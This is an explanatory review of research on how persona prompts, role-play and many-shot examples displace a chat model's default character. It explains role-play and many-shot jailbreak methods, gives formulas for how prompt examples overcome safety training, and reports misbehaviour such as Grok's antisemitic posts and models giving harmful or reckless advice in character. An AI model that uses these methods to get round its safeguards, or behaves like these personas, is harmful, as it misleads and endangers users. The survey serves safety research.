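The typical and left-leaning users rated manipulative tweets almost a point lower, but the right-leaning user didn't. If this pattern is general, a two-word label can remove a model's caution about inflammatory language as well as change its opinions. But the result may partly depend on the content of these tweets. In 3,532 passages from news articles, manipulative techniques widened the gap between the left-leaning and right-leaning users only from 0.24 to 0.52 points, compared with 0.08 to 1.02 for the tweets. The "typical social media user" is also an assigned character, so its scores aren't those of the default Assistant.

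### Moral judgement under a persona

Personas have had smaller effects on everyday moral judgements. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025), researchers tested four models with 500 personas, each combining an age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality traits. The models rated 131 disputes between people who knew each other, on a scale from 1 (the narrator is strongly to blame) to 5 (the others are). The disputes came from a Reddit forum where narrators ask whether they were in the wrong, and the researchers chose ones that divided human judges evenly.

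Human judges averaged 3 on these disputes. With no persona, GPT-4o averaged 2.86, so it blamed the narrator slightly more than they did. The persona's political ideology and personality had the strongest effects, with libertarian leftists the most lenient towards the narrator and authoritarian rightists the harshest. But every group of GPT-4o personas still averaged below 3, so no group came to put more blame on the other people in the dispute. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick behaved similarly, but Alibaba's Qwen3 235B didn't tend to blame the narrator.

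The two designs differ too much to show that moral views are harder to move than political ones. In the moral study, ideology was one item in a list of six, not the subject of a whole paragraph. Each group average covers 131 disputes, so reversals on individual disputes could cancel out. The personas were also ordinary people with ordinary disagreements. Characters who approve of cruelty are a separate test, which involves harmful requests as well as opinions.

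The assigned personas carried over into debate. The researchers paired personas that disagreed about a dispute and let them debate for up to five rounds. Libertarian personas reached agreement most often, while authoritarian ones argued for longer and agreed less.

### Whether assigned partisans resemble real ones

A model might move far from its default persona and still be bad at imitating the person it is told to be. Researchers who use language models to simulate survey respondents have studied this closely, because their results depend on accurate imitation.

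*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models exaggerate the differences between groups on attitudes linked to identity, although a common fear was that they would blur them. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in their attitudes to gender roles, compared with 60% to 69% among simulated respondents. For confidence in banks, political views explain about 1.5% of the variation among real people and up to 67% among one model's simulated respondents.

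*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos, 2026) traced some of this exaggeration to particular sentences. The researchers turned answers from the 2020 American National Election Studies into personas, with a sentence for each fact about the respondent. If someone had rated a party or group at 10 or below out of 100, the persona included a sentence saying they hated it. If the rating was 90 or above, the sentence said they loved it. When the personas were asked to rate both parties, the gap between their ratings of their own party and the opposing one was 15 points larger than among the real respondents. When the researchers deleted the sentences about love and hate, the gap shrank to the real value.

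Even with those statements deleted, nearly all Democratic personas still called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and Republican personas said the same of Democrats. This began to change only when the researchers also deleted the sentence naming the persona's party. The main results come from GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, but newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini, behaved similarly.

The researchers suspect that the problem comes from how models interpret descriptions. A survey records where people stand on an issue but usually not how much they care about it. Someone who dislikes a party may give it little thought between elections, while a model treats the written dislike as an instruction that always applies. Adding an unrelated love or hatred of soccer to the descriptions left the personas just as polarised.

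The exaggeration in individual personas led to segregation when they interacted. On a simulated social network of 500 full personas, almost none followed a member of the other party. As the researchers removed partisan sentences from the personas, the share of cross-party follows rose towards the 21.5% that an earlier study had found among American legislators on Twitter. No version of the personas matched all the real-world figures, so the researchers warn against treating a match on any one figure as proof that a simulation is realistic.

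Real partisans also differ from one another more than simulated ones do. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that giving simulated members of a party stable individual differences helps, but making the model's answers more random doesn't fix the problem. Randomness makes a persona contradict itself from one occasion to the next, whereas real people with unusual opinions tend to keep them. The evidence comes from three American surveys, and other party systems may differ.

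*Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (Liu, Diab and Fried, 2024) tested how well seven models could write as people with unusual combinations of opinions, such as a liberal who supports higher military spending. The models took the requested stance 9.7% less reliably when it was unusual for the group, and sometimes wrote the stereotypical opinion instead. Such people are common, since 44.5% of self-described liberal or conservative Americans in the survey behind the study held at least one of the ten beliefs most typical of the other side.

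In the same experiment, which used models that are now old, a model's own answer to a survey question hardly predicted which side it would argue more reliably; the two matched 51.5% of the time. Versions of Meta's Llama trained on human feedback took the assigned stance 90.3% of the time, compared with 81.1% for versions trained only on example conversations. The kind of training that gives the Assistant its manner may therefore also make the Assistant easier to replace by instruction, though the models trained on human feedback portrayed each persona with less variety.

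Newer models have similar trouble with mixed politics. Bućan and colleagues ran two follow-up tests with personas that combined an economic position with a social one, such as an economically left-wing traditionalist. All seven models came closer to the familiar pairings (left with progressive, right with traditional) than to the reverse. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, an authoritarian leftist persona moved economic answers to the left, with an average of 74% in the intended direction, but only 48% of social answers pointed towards authority, slightly below chance.

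Three of the models in those follow-up tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed fairly close to their default positions under all the combined personas. The positions they reached enclosed only 10% to 15% of the possible area, compared with 23% to 39% for the other four models. This was the strongest resistance in the audit, although the same three models had readily adopted hardline positions when the persona concerned only one dimension. They may lack a ready-made character that fits the combination. Or the test itself may have limited their movement, because many statements affect several scales at once, so a shift on one scale also shifts the others. The researchers couldn't distinguish between these explanations. If the first is right, a chat model can easily take on a recognisable character, including an extreme one, but can't voice just any view on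 command.

### Grok in July 2025

The best-known case of instructions displacing a product's default persona involved Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X. On 8 July 2025, Grok's account posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised publicly on 12 July and blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, which it said was independent of the underlying language model. According to the company, the update was active for 16 hours and restored outdated instructions for Grok to be blunt, not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone and context of the posts it was answering.

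None of these instructions assigned Grok an ideology or told it to praise Hitler. xAI said they led Grok to put an engaging reply ahead of its usual values, and so to reinforce hateful opinions already in a thread. The audits mostly measure whether a model obeys an instruction to adopt a named persona. In Grok's case, an instruction about manner, combined with other people's posts, produced a hostile character that xAI hadn't requested, which is stronger evidence that the model's disposition isn't robust.

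This is still a single case, and the explanation comes from a company with an interest in blaming its instructions rather than its model. Some users were also deliberately provoking the chatbot. Outsiders can't repeat the episode with the same code and model, so they can't tell how much the earlier training contributed. Two months earlier, in May 2025, Grok had begun bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, which xAI attributed to an unauthorised change to its prompt. In both cases, by xAI's account, a small edit to text that users don't normally see changed how Grok answered people across a public platform.

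## Role-play and whether the model adopts the values of its role

A chat model playing a character will sometimes answer a request that it would refuse as the Assistant. For example, the Assistant usually declines to help people cheat in their studies, but the model may help when it plays an embittered tutor who used to be honest.

*Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs* (Cintas, Rateike and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies from 2023, one by Deshpande and colleagues as evidence that personas can bring out toxic replies, and one by Shah and colleagues on roles that get round a model's safety training. Lu and colleagues used characters from Shah and colleagues to test how three open models respond to harmful requests. The models gave harmful answers 65.3% to 88.5% of the time when playing a role, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% without a role. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026)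 also found that role-play lowered refusals in four models. Tests like these examine the model alone, without the external filters that commercial products often add.

Models are nevertheless poor at playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that their portrayals of characters became steadily less faithful as the characters became less moral. The biggest drop came with the step to selfish characters, and the hardest traits to portray were deceit and manipulation. Models with strong safety training did disproportionately badly, while general conversational skill predicted little about how well a model played villains. These results count against the idea that models can play a villain as easily as a mild partisan. They don't contradict the results on harmful requests, because a model can supply harmful content while playing a villain unconvincingly.

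### Reporting, acting and changed evaluations

Suppose a user asks a model playing a swindler whether it's wrong to cheat a widow out of her savings, and the model says no. It may only be reporting what a swindler would say. It may be answering as the swindler while some of its activations still represent the fraud as wrong, much as an actor keeps his own opinions on stage. Or its evaluation may have changed, so that its internal computations treat the fraud as good while the role lasts.

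The reply is the same in all of these cases, so researchers have to look inside the model, mostly with linear probes. To build a probe for truth, they record the activations x while the model processes statements known to be true or false, then find weights w and a constant b that make the score w·x + b high for true statements and low for false ones. They can then apply the same probe while the model is in character. If a false claim that the character believes scores much higher than it does out of character, the model's evaluation of the claim may have changed.

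*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B on 15 personas, made up of ten historical figures such as Darwin and five general types from the same periods. For each persona, it collected false claims that the character would have believed (for Darwin, that an ether carries light waves) and false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. When given a persona in a system prompt, Llama answered every question about its name, birthplace or occupation in character, so it was doing more than reporting the character's views.

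Fine-tuning Llama on 300 in-character answers per persona raised the truth score of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05, to 0.43, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. True statements that the character would also have accepted scored 0.86.

A behavioural test gave a similar result, which suggests that the model was acting rather than adopting the character's beliefs. The researchers had the model assert one of the character's false beliefs, then told it that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned Llama stood by these beliefs 14.2% of the time, compared with 64.9% for true claims that the character accepted. It often backed down without leaving the role, for example by giving up Darwin's mistaken belief while still speaking as Darwin.

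More thorough training can make a model adopt a role more deeply. After Llama was trained on a written account of a character's voice and outlook, and then on its own descriptions of itself as that character, it defended the false beliefs 62.3% of the time and its truth scores moved further. But these beliefs all concern facts that modern science has settled. A model might keep its factual beliefs while playing a role and still change what it treats as desirable.

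### Preferences under seven personas

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) studied what models in different roles prefer to do. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B pairs of tasks and had the model choose one from each pair to complete. The 6,000 tasks included maths problems, coding, fiction and harmful requests. The researchers used the choices to calculate a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more readily the model picks that task over others. They then trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations at the end of the request.

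The researchers trained the main probe on the default Assistant, with no persona in the prompt. Its predictions of the Assistant's utilities for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the actual utilities on Gemma and 0.94 on Qwen. They then measured Gemma's preferences in six other roles: an AI that claims to have experiences, a mathematician, a strategist who craves power, a contrarian, a slacker and an evil character who enjoys suffering.

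A probe trained on the Assistant persona predicted the evil persona's utilities with a correlation of +0.24, even though the two personas' utilities have a correlation of −0.15 with each other. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, it would predict the evil persona's choices no better than the Assistant's own utilities do. When the researchers trained a probe on each persona and tested it on every other, the probe predicted better than the training persona's utilities in all 42 pairings.

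The personas therefore represent preferences in partly shared ways, but no single representation works for all of them. The correlation of 0.24 is weak, and each probe also carried over the preferences of the persona it came from. When neither persona was the Assistant, the predictions correlated at 0.67 with the preferences of the persona the probe came from, but at only 0.43 with those of the persona it was supposed to predict.

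The clearest sign of changed evaluations came from 500 harmful requests, each matched with a harmless one on the same topic. The researchers supplied a reply that carried out the request and read the probe at the end of it. The harmful versions scored 4.52 points lower than the harmless ones under the Assistant, but 1.15 points higher under the evil persona. A comparison probe that used a separate model's encoding of the same conversations showed no reversal, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the result. But the reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. In Qwen, the gap shrank towards zero without changing sign.

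Gilg and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects Gemma's choices. They added it to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across the six assigned personas, the chance of choosing a given task was about 95% when they added the direction and about 5% when they subtracted it. The evil persona would choose helpful tasks, against its description, so the direction doesn't just strengthen obedience to the persona prompt. In open conversation, the same intervention made the evil persona more evil but left the Assistant's evilness at the bottom of the scale. The direction seems to represent whatever the current character favours, rather than a fixed set of preferences.

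If the model kept the Assistant's preferences in every role, some trace of them should appear in all the probes. The researchers tested this by removing the influence of the two personas in each pairing and comparing what was left with the preferences of the others. The remainder resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and it resembled the Assistant's about as much as those of two other roles. This is evidence against the model retaining the Assistant's disapproval while it plays a villain, at least in a form that this kind of probe can detect.

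If a probe for what a model favours reverses when the model plays a villain, that is weaker evidence that the model has adopted the villain's values than that it represents them. To write a villain, a model has to work out what he wants, and a novelist does the same without wanting it. A probe for "what this character favours" would reverse whether or not the model had adopted the villain's values.

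Several results also limit how far the findings extend. The intervention barely affected Qwen's choices in a small pilot on ten pairs of tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen into a sadist, probes no longer transferred between the sadist and the Assistant (the correlations were −0.10 and +0.05), though they did transfer for a set of characters fine-tuned from the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may compress the preferences of different personas into a shared space, while larger ones keep them separate.

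### Truth and morality from a partisan viewpoint

A political viewpoint affects a much wider set of associations than a taste for particular tasks does. In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) examined how a one-sentence instruction to respond as an American liberal Democrat or conservative Republican changes the relations between concepts inside a model. They studied eight open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters and compared the two personas with an empty system prompt and with an instruction to be a helpful assistant.

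The researchers recorded the activations for 9,493 common words and built 33 axes from pairs of opposites, such as good and bad, soft and hard, or liberal and conservative. Each axis is the average difference between ten pairs of words:

a = (1/10) Σ_j (h(positive_j) − h(negative_j))

Here h is the model's activation for a word. The cosine of the angle between two axes shows how closely the model links the two concepts, with 1 for the same direction, 0 for no relation and −1 for opposite directions.

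In Llama 3.1 8B with no system prompt, the liberal–conservative axis had almost no relation to the good–bad axis. "Good" aligned with "liberal" under the liberal persona (0.39) and with "conservative" under the conservative persona (0.47). Other links also changed in ways that political psychologists would recognise. For example, "collective" aligned with "strong" and "successful" under the liberal persona but had hardly any relation to either under the conservative one.

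The differences between the two personas were similar across models, with an average correlation of 0.84. They also resembled the differences between two much simpler language models that the researchers trained separately on liberal and conservative news, podcasts and campaign emails, with a correlation of 0.64. One sentence therefore seems to call up associations that the model learned from partisan writing. This fits the description of a base model as a mixture of voices.

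These changes also affected the model's answers. When Kozlowski and colleagues pushed the activations along one axis, such as soft–hard, the model's ratings also changed on others, such as good–bad. When the model played the conservative persona, that persona's own alignments predicted these side effects best (a correlation of 0.74), followed by the helpful assistant's (0.64) and the liberal persona's (0.57). When it played the liberal persona, the liberal alignments predicted them best, followed by the assistant's and then the conservative persona's.

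To study truth and morality, the researchers trained probes on uncontroversial material while the model had no persona. The facts came from Wikipedia, and the moral examples were everyday actions, such as lying to a supervisor about being ill. Three kinds of probe separated true from false statements with 94% to 99% accuracy, and acceptable from unacceptable actions with about 99% accuracy. When the model took on political personas, accuracy on this material stayed high, except that one truth probe fell from 97% to 88% under the conservative persona.

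On contested questions, the same probes gave different readings for different personas. For factual claims that liberals tend to endorse, the standard probe's median probability of "true" was 86% with no persona, 98% under the liberal persona, and well below 50% under the conservative one. For actions that conservatives tend to endorse, the median probability of "acceptable" ranged across probes from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one. These figures come from Llama 3.1 8B. Readings from the other models mostly shifted in the same directions, but by varying amounts, and one truth probe on the small Gemma 3 4B shifted in the opposite direction.

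A role can therefore change how a model represents a disputed claim while leaving ordinary facts and everyday morality in place. Some disputed claims also changed little, and Llama rarely denied that climate change is real even when playing a conservative. Sturgeon and colleagues may have found only a small shift for a similar reason, since their characters' mistakes were also about settled facts.

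A probe that separates true from false statements may be tracking something that usually goes along with truth, such as what the speaker would endorse. A liberal and a conservative endorse the same ordinary facts, so high accuracy on those facts can't rule this out. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and that it should give the opposite of each real answer. After a couple of examples, their probes for factuality and for ethics both reversed. It would be a mistake to read this reversal as a change in the model's values.

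By changing the activations, Gilg and colleagues showed that a direction can influence a model's choices, which a probe alone can't show. But the model may not normally depend on that direction. When they removed the preference direction from Gemma, 98% to 99% of its choices stayed the same.

### Whether fiction is harmless because it is labelled as fiction

Instructions for a fraud work equally well when a fictional swindler recites them, so the common defence of role-play, that everyone involved knows it is pretend, does not apply to usable information. For opinions and values, the defence depends on whether labelling the role as pretend stops the model from carrying them outside the role.

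Lampinen and colleagues found that it partly does. They first retrained their factuality probe on opposite-day examples as well as normal ones, so that the game no longer reversed it. They then gave Gemma the text of earlier conversations as though it had taken part in them. In one, a model discussed its own consciousness, and in another it talked about the spiritual power of chakras and ended by calling itself a god. For each set of yes-or-no questions, they calculated a margin:

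margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

Here φ is the probe's score for an answer to question q, a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ is the false one. A negative margin means the probe scores the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

The margin stayed positive for general science questions but became negative for questions about the subject of the conversation. Gemma's accuracy changed as well, falling from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had very little effect, and a story about a conscious language model with Gemma's own name had somewhat more. Explicit fiction therefore seems safer than a conversation in which the model has apparently spoken as the character. However, most role-play with chatbots is conversational, and the comparison covers only a few conversations and two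 stories.

In a scripted argument between two models about whether they were conscious, Gemma's representations switched back and forth as it took each side. Lampinen and colleagues see this as evidence of role-play rather than a lasting change in belief. But some effects spread beyond the topic of conversation. After the chakra conversation, Gemma's accuracy on basic questions about itself, such as whether it is a large language model, fell from 90% to 63.3%.

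*Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that seven models assigned personas drifted back towards their baseline behaviour over longer conversations, especially in dialogues with a task to complete. This could happen because the default disposition is robust, or because the persona instruction loses influence as more text follows it.

The default also limits what characters do. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models play the characters in forty stories taken from books and scripts, and compared their decisions with and without the persona. The characters remained recognisable, but the plots moved away from the originals. The model's default already covered most of what the persona called for, and it restricted the character where the two differed. A model may speak as a ruthless character and still make fairly mild decisions for him. In Gilg and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the evil persona chose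 different tasks than the Assistant did. Those choices were between pieces of text to write, and the decisions in *ANIMASK* were moves in a simulated story, so neither study shows how a model playing a role would use tools that affect the outside world.

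## Many examples in the prompt

A prompt can give a model a persona without naming or describing it. If the prompt contains several exchanges in which someone answers questions as a zealot, the model is likely to answer the next question as a zealot too. This is called in-context learning, and developers rely on it for ordinary work, such as showing a model a few finished reports so that it writes the next one in the same style.

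### How examples change the weights of the voices

The description of a base model as a mixture of voices leads to a formula for how much each example should matter. Voice k starts with weight w_k. After the model has read some text x, Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, changes that weight to

P(k | x) = w_k p_k(x) / Σ_j w_j p_j(x)

Each voice's weight is multiplied by the probability that the voice would have written the text, and the results are divided by their sum so that the new weights add up to 1. Voices that were more likely than average to have written the text gain weight, and the others lose it.

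The calculation is simpler with odds, the probability of the voice divided by the probability of all the others. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so after n examples x_1 to x_n,

log odds of k = log [w_k / (1 − w_k)] + Σ_i log [p_k(x_i) / p_rest(x_i)]

Here p_rest is the probability that the other voices together assign to an example, and both probabilities take the earlier examples into account. The first term is the prior log odds. Each term in the sum is a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much better voice k predicts that example than the other voices. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, so an example worth 2 nats is about 7.4 times as probable in voice k as in the other voices.

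Suppose a fanatic's voice has a prior probability of one in a million, or log odds of −13.8, and each example in the prompt adds 2 nats to those log odds. Seven examples add 14 nats, which raises the odds to just above even, and ten raise the probability to about 99.8%.

| Examples | Prior of one in a million | Prior of one in a trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.3% | under 0.001% |
| 7 | 55% | 0.0001% |
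| 10 | 99.8% | 0.05% |
| 14 | over 99.9% | 59% |
| 17 | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The change is sudden. With the higher prior, four examples have almost no effect, but the fanatic's probability rises from 2% to 98% between the fifth example and the ninth.

If the fanatic were a million times rarer, the number of examples needed for even odds would only rise from 7 to 14. A mild partisan with a prior of one in a hundred would need 3 examples. If models work like this, a fanatic is only slightly harder to produce than a partisan, as one would expect if moderation is a default mode.

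No amount of evidence could overcome a prior of exactly zero, because its logarithm is minus infinity. Ordinary training doesn't reduce a persona's prior to zero, since a language model gives every possible token some probability. But a model that could produce any fanatical sentence by chance doesn't necessarily have a fanatical persona, which would have to keep producing such sentences once it had started.

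### A theorem about long enough prompts

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this reasoning into a theorem. They give every sentence a score for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and write the model's output as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

P = w P₋ + (1 − w) P₊

The theorem makes three assumptions:

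- The bad part's weight w is greater than zero.
- Each new sentence sampled from the bad part adds, on average, more than β nats of evidence for it, however much text came before.
- The bad part's average score is never above some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

If these hold, then for any small number ε there is a prompt that brings the average score of the whole model below γ + ε. The prompt needs at most this many sentences:

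(1/β) (log 1/w + log 1/ε + log 4)

With β at 2 and ε at 0.1, that comes to 9 sentences when w is one in a million and 16 when w is one in a trillion.

Some common safeguards make the necessary prompt longer but don't remove the problem. If the system generates 100 answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the bound rises by log 100 / β, or about 2.3 sentences in this example. If a developer puts instructions to behave well at the start, the bound grows in proportion to their length. In a conversation, an early polite refusal from the model is evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user needs more text in total than in a single prompt.

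The first assumption is easy to satisfy, since one can divide any distribution over text into two parts. The third is much stronger because it requires the bad part to behave badly after every possible prompt, including one that asks for an apology or a recipe. The personas models adopt don't seem this persistent, since those in *Persistent Personas?* drifted back towards the model's baseline as conversations went on. It is also unclear whether post-training preserves the mixture. Wolf and colleagues justify the mixture partly by the different sources of the training text, but post-training rewards preferred answers and doesn't try to reproduce how often each source would say something.

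The second assumption is that the evidence arrives at a steady rate. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that if the rate declines, the necessary length may depend on w differently. They also score only the next sentence, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a long answer will be bad throughout. The proof builds its prompt from the bad part, and nobody can extract that part from a real model.

Their experiments therefore used a stand-in, a copy of Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat trained to show the unwanted side of a trait. For two traits, agreeableness and opposition to immigration, they estimated log 1/w at 18 to 30, which puts the prior between roughly one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. They estimated β at 5 to 20 nats per sentence, far more than the 2 nats in the example above. For agreeableness, these estimates predicted that the model would change after about three sentences, and it did.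 The default instructions to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence. The stand-in only approximates the model's bad part, and the model is now old, but the result suggests that a very small prior can offer little protection.

The estimates also suggest that safety training may have two opposite effects, making a bad voice rarer but also easier to tell apart from the Assistant. The evidence per sentence was about five times as strong in the chat model as in the base model, so each example may count for more after training. If training cut the prior probability of the bad voice from one in a million to one in a trillion but raised the evidence per example from 2 nats to 10, the number of examples needed for even odds would fall from 7 to 3. Wolf and colleagues present this as a conjecture.

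### The power law of 2024

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of long prompts, though it used what are now older models, such as GPT-4, Claude 2.0 and Llama 2 70B. The models were given up to hundreds of examples of an assistant behaving badly. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 were enough to make all five models tested give malign answers to questions about their personality. Ordinary chat products didn't let users insert an invented conversation, so the basic method required a developer interface.

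The researchers measured how improbable a harmful answer remained after n examples, and found a power law:

−E[log P(harmful answer)] = C n^(−a) + K

The left side is the average penalty for predicting the harmful answer, so it falls as the answer becomes more likely. C sets the starting level, a sets how fast the penalty falls as examples accumulate, and K is the level it approaches. If K is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes.

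The same kind of curve described how models learned harmless tasks, such as trivia and common-sense reasoning, from examples. Anil and colleagues take this as some evidence that harmful examples work through ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers would find it hard to remove the vulnerability without also making models worse at learning from examples, one of their most useful abilities. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also tended to learn faster from examples, so they needed fewer.

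Safety training raised C but didn't reduce a. When K is zero, reducing the penalty to a level L takes (C/L)^(1/a) examples. If a is 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of examples needed, but a long enough prompt still works. Even training on such prompts, with up to ten examples each, left a largely unchanged. Surrounding a prompt of 205 examples with a written warning, however, cut the success rate in one category from 61% to 2%.

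The variety of the examples also mattered. Examples from a single category of harm, discrimination, didn't make Claude 2.0 comply with requests involving deception, but a mix of all the other categories did. The updating formula offers a plausible explanation. Examples of a single fault fit a character with only that fault about as well as they fit a generally unscrupulous one, while a varied set fits only the unscrupulous character.

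### Why later examples may count for less

The simple formula predicts that a voice stays improbable at first, becomes dominant within a few examples, and then approaches its maximum probability exponentially fast. This differs from a power law, which describes a gradual change over hundreds of examples. Averaging could explain some of the difference, because many sudden changes at different points would look gradual when combined. Later examples might also add less evidence than earlier ones.

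Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared the two forms directly. In their version, the probability of the next example after n examples is

(w₁ p₁^(cn+1) + w₂ p₂^(cn+1)) / (w₁ p₁^(cn) + w₂ p₂^(cn))

p₁ is the probability the demonstrated voice gives to one of its own examples, p₂ is the probability the alternative voice gives to the same example, and c is a fitted number for how strongly each example counts. As n grows, the terms for the voice with the higher probability dominate the numerator and denominator, and the result approaches p₁.

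Arora and colleagues fitted this formula, two power laws and a logistic curve to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters. Average errors ranged from 0.160 to 0.168, and most differences between formulas weren't statistically significant. On small models trained from scratch on artificial data, the Bayesian formula best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the ordinary power law. They say their results are compatible with models updating by Bayes' rule but don't prove it, because other formulas fit about as well.

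The numbers in the Bayesian formula have a meaning, so researchers can check which of them post-training changes. In Llama 3.1 8B, the chat version gave unsafe behaviour a lower prior than the base version did. But with enough examples, the probability of the unsafe behaviour still rose to its maximum in both. Post-training seems to have made this behaviour less likely at the start without removing the model's ability to recognise and continue it.

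That may not be true of all post-training. In the small artificial models, light training on one favoured kind of text mostly changed the priors. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected texts also changed what the models had learned about each kind of text, including the favoured one. Developers may therefore be able to weaken a voice itself, though this would also weaken other abilities to some extent.

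The idea that evidence weakens as it accumulates is central to Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They make the evidence from N examples grow as N^(1−α), where α is a discount between 0 and 1. Their full formula is

log odds = b + g N^(1−α) + s m

Here b is the prior log odds and g is the strength of the evidence. The last term is for steering, in which researchers add a direction to the model's activations; m is the size of the addition and s is its effect per unit. In this formula, steering has the same effect as changing the prior, because it shifts the log odds by an amount that doesn't depend on the examples.

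Without steering, the voice reaches even odds at

N* = (−b / g)^(1/(1−α))

With a discount of zero, this reduces to the simple formula. With a discount of 0.5 (chosen only for illustration), a prior of one in a million and g at 2, it takes 48 examples instead of 7 to reach even odds, and 100 instead of 10 to reach 99.8%. If the prior is one in a trillion, reaching even odds takes 191 examples instead of 14. A lower prior therefore offers considerably more protection with discounting than it does under the simple formula, although a finite number of examples can still overcome it.

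Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, with five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each example asked whether the model would make a certain statement and gave the persona's answer, yes or no. They used up to 128 examples and several steering strengths. On data held out from the fitting, the predicted and actual probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98. The predicted and observed crossover points, where a persona takes over, had a correlation of 0.97.

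As the formula implies, steering towards a persona reduced the number of examples needed, and steering away from it increased it. Personas that were more natural for the model to begin with, such as someone interested in science, took over after fewer examples. A model can therefore be close to a crossover without its answers showing it, and a few more examples or a slight change to its activations can abruptly change those answers.

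These results come from small models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, and from questions with only two possible answers. The steering term holds only for moderate strengths, and steering had no clear effect in one other small model. Agreeing with a psychopath's statements is also very different from acting like a psychopath when a user asks for help. Bigelow and colleagues leave open whether the formula applies to larger and more capable models.

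### Narrow examples and answers on other subjects

Emergent misalignment was first found after fine-tuning, but examples in the prompt can also produce it. Afonin and colleagues reported this in 2025. They attribute it to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context strengthened the effect.

In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models with only eight examples of reckless advice, about either personal finance or extreme sports. The models then answered 64 open-ended questions, most of them about other subjects. In one condition, the advice appeared as earlier answers in a pattern for the models to continue. In the other, the same advice appeared word for word as documents to consult.

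For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the rate of misaligned answers was higher in the first condition than in the second, by 30.0 percentage points for finance and 31.6 for sports. With the documents, the rate stayed below 1%. The researchers repeated the test with ten different sets of eight examples for each subject, and the gap ranged from 11 to 44 points. To check that the model wasn't just giving more advice of the same kind, they removed every question related to money, physical risk, medicine, illegality or vulnerable people. On the remaining 35 questions, the finance examples still produced 28.6% misaligned answers, compared with 1.1% for the documents. In one answer, the model told a lonely person who had moved abroad that they should cut off their existing social support.

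This differs from the 2024 result, in which narrow examples didn't carry over to another category. But the two tests weren't the same. Anil and colleagues asked for harmful material that the model would normally refuse, whereas most of the questions here were innocent and the model only had to answer them badly.

The gap between the two conditions is hard to explain if harmful text displaces the Assistant just by being in the context. The updating formula can accommodate the gap, because the update depends on how much more probable the text is from one persona than from another. A reckless adviser is much more likely than a careful one to give reckless advice. But a careful writer may well quote reckless advice in a document, so quoted advice is weak evidence about who is writing.

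Further tests support this interpretation. When Liu and colleagues kept the documents but asked Gemini to continue in their style and attitude, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 68.0%. The same request with sensible documents of matching length and subject produced no misaligned answers. Misalignment therefore required both harmful content and a reason for the model to continue that behaviour. The researchers point out that ordinary obedience would produce the same pattern, since a model told to imitate its documents would give misaligned answers only when the documents were harmful. That objection applies less to the original examples, which came without any explicit request to adopt an attitude.

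Models also differed in whose behaviour they continued. When told to follow the earlier pattern, Gemini did so whether the bad advice appeared as its own past answers or as the output of a software tool. xAI's Grok 4.1 followed its own supposed answers in 35.2% of cases for finance and 19.0% for sports, but followed the tool's output less than 2% of the time. When a system prompt marked the material as untrusted evidence, two kinds of prompt that had produced misaligned answers from Gemini in 40% to 56% of cases produced none in 105 attempts each, for both subjects. The researchers didn't test prompts optimised to get around this system prompt.

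Several models didn't change, which is the strongest evidence against a general weakness. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no gap. A set of smaller open models showed no consistent effect even with 128 examples, and mostly refused or became incoherent. Grok 4.1 showed smaller gaps than Gemini, 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 for examples that stated false beliefs, and Kimi K2.5 showed a weaker effect for false beliefs.

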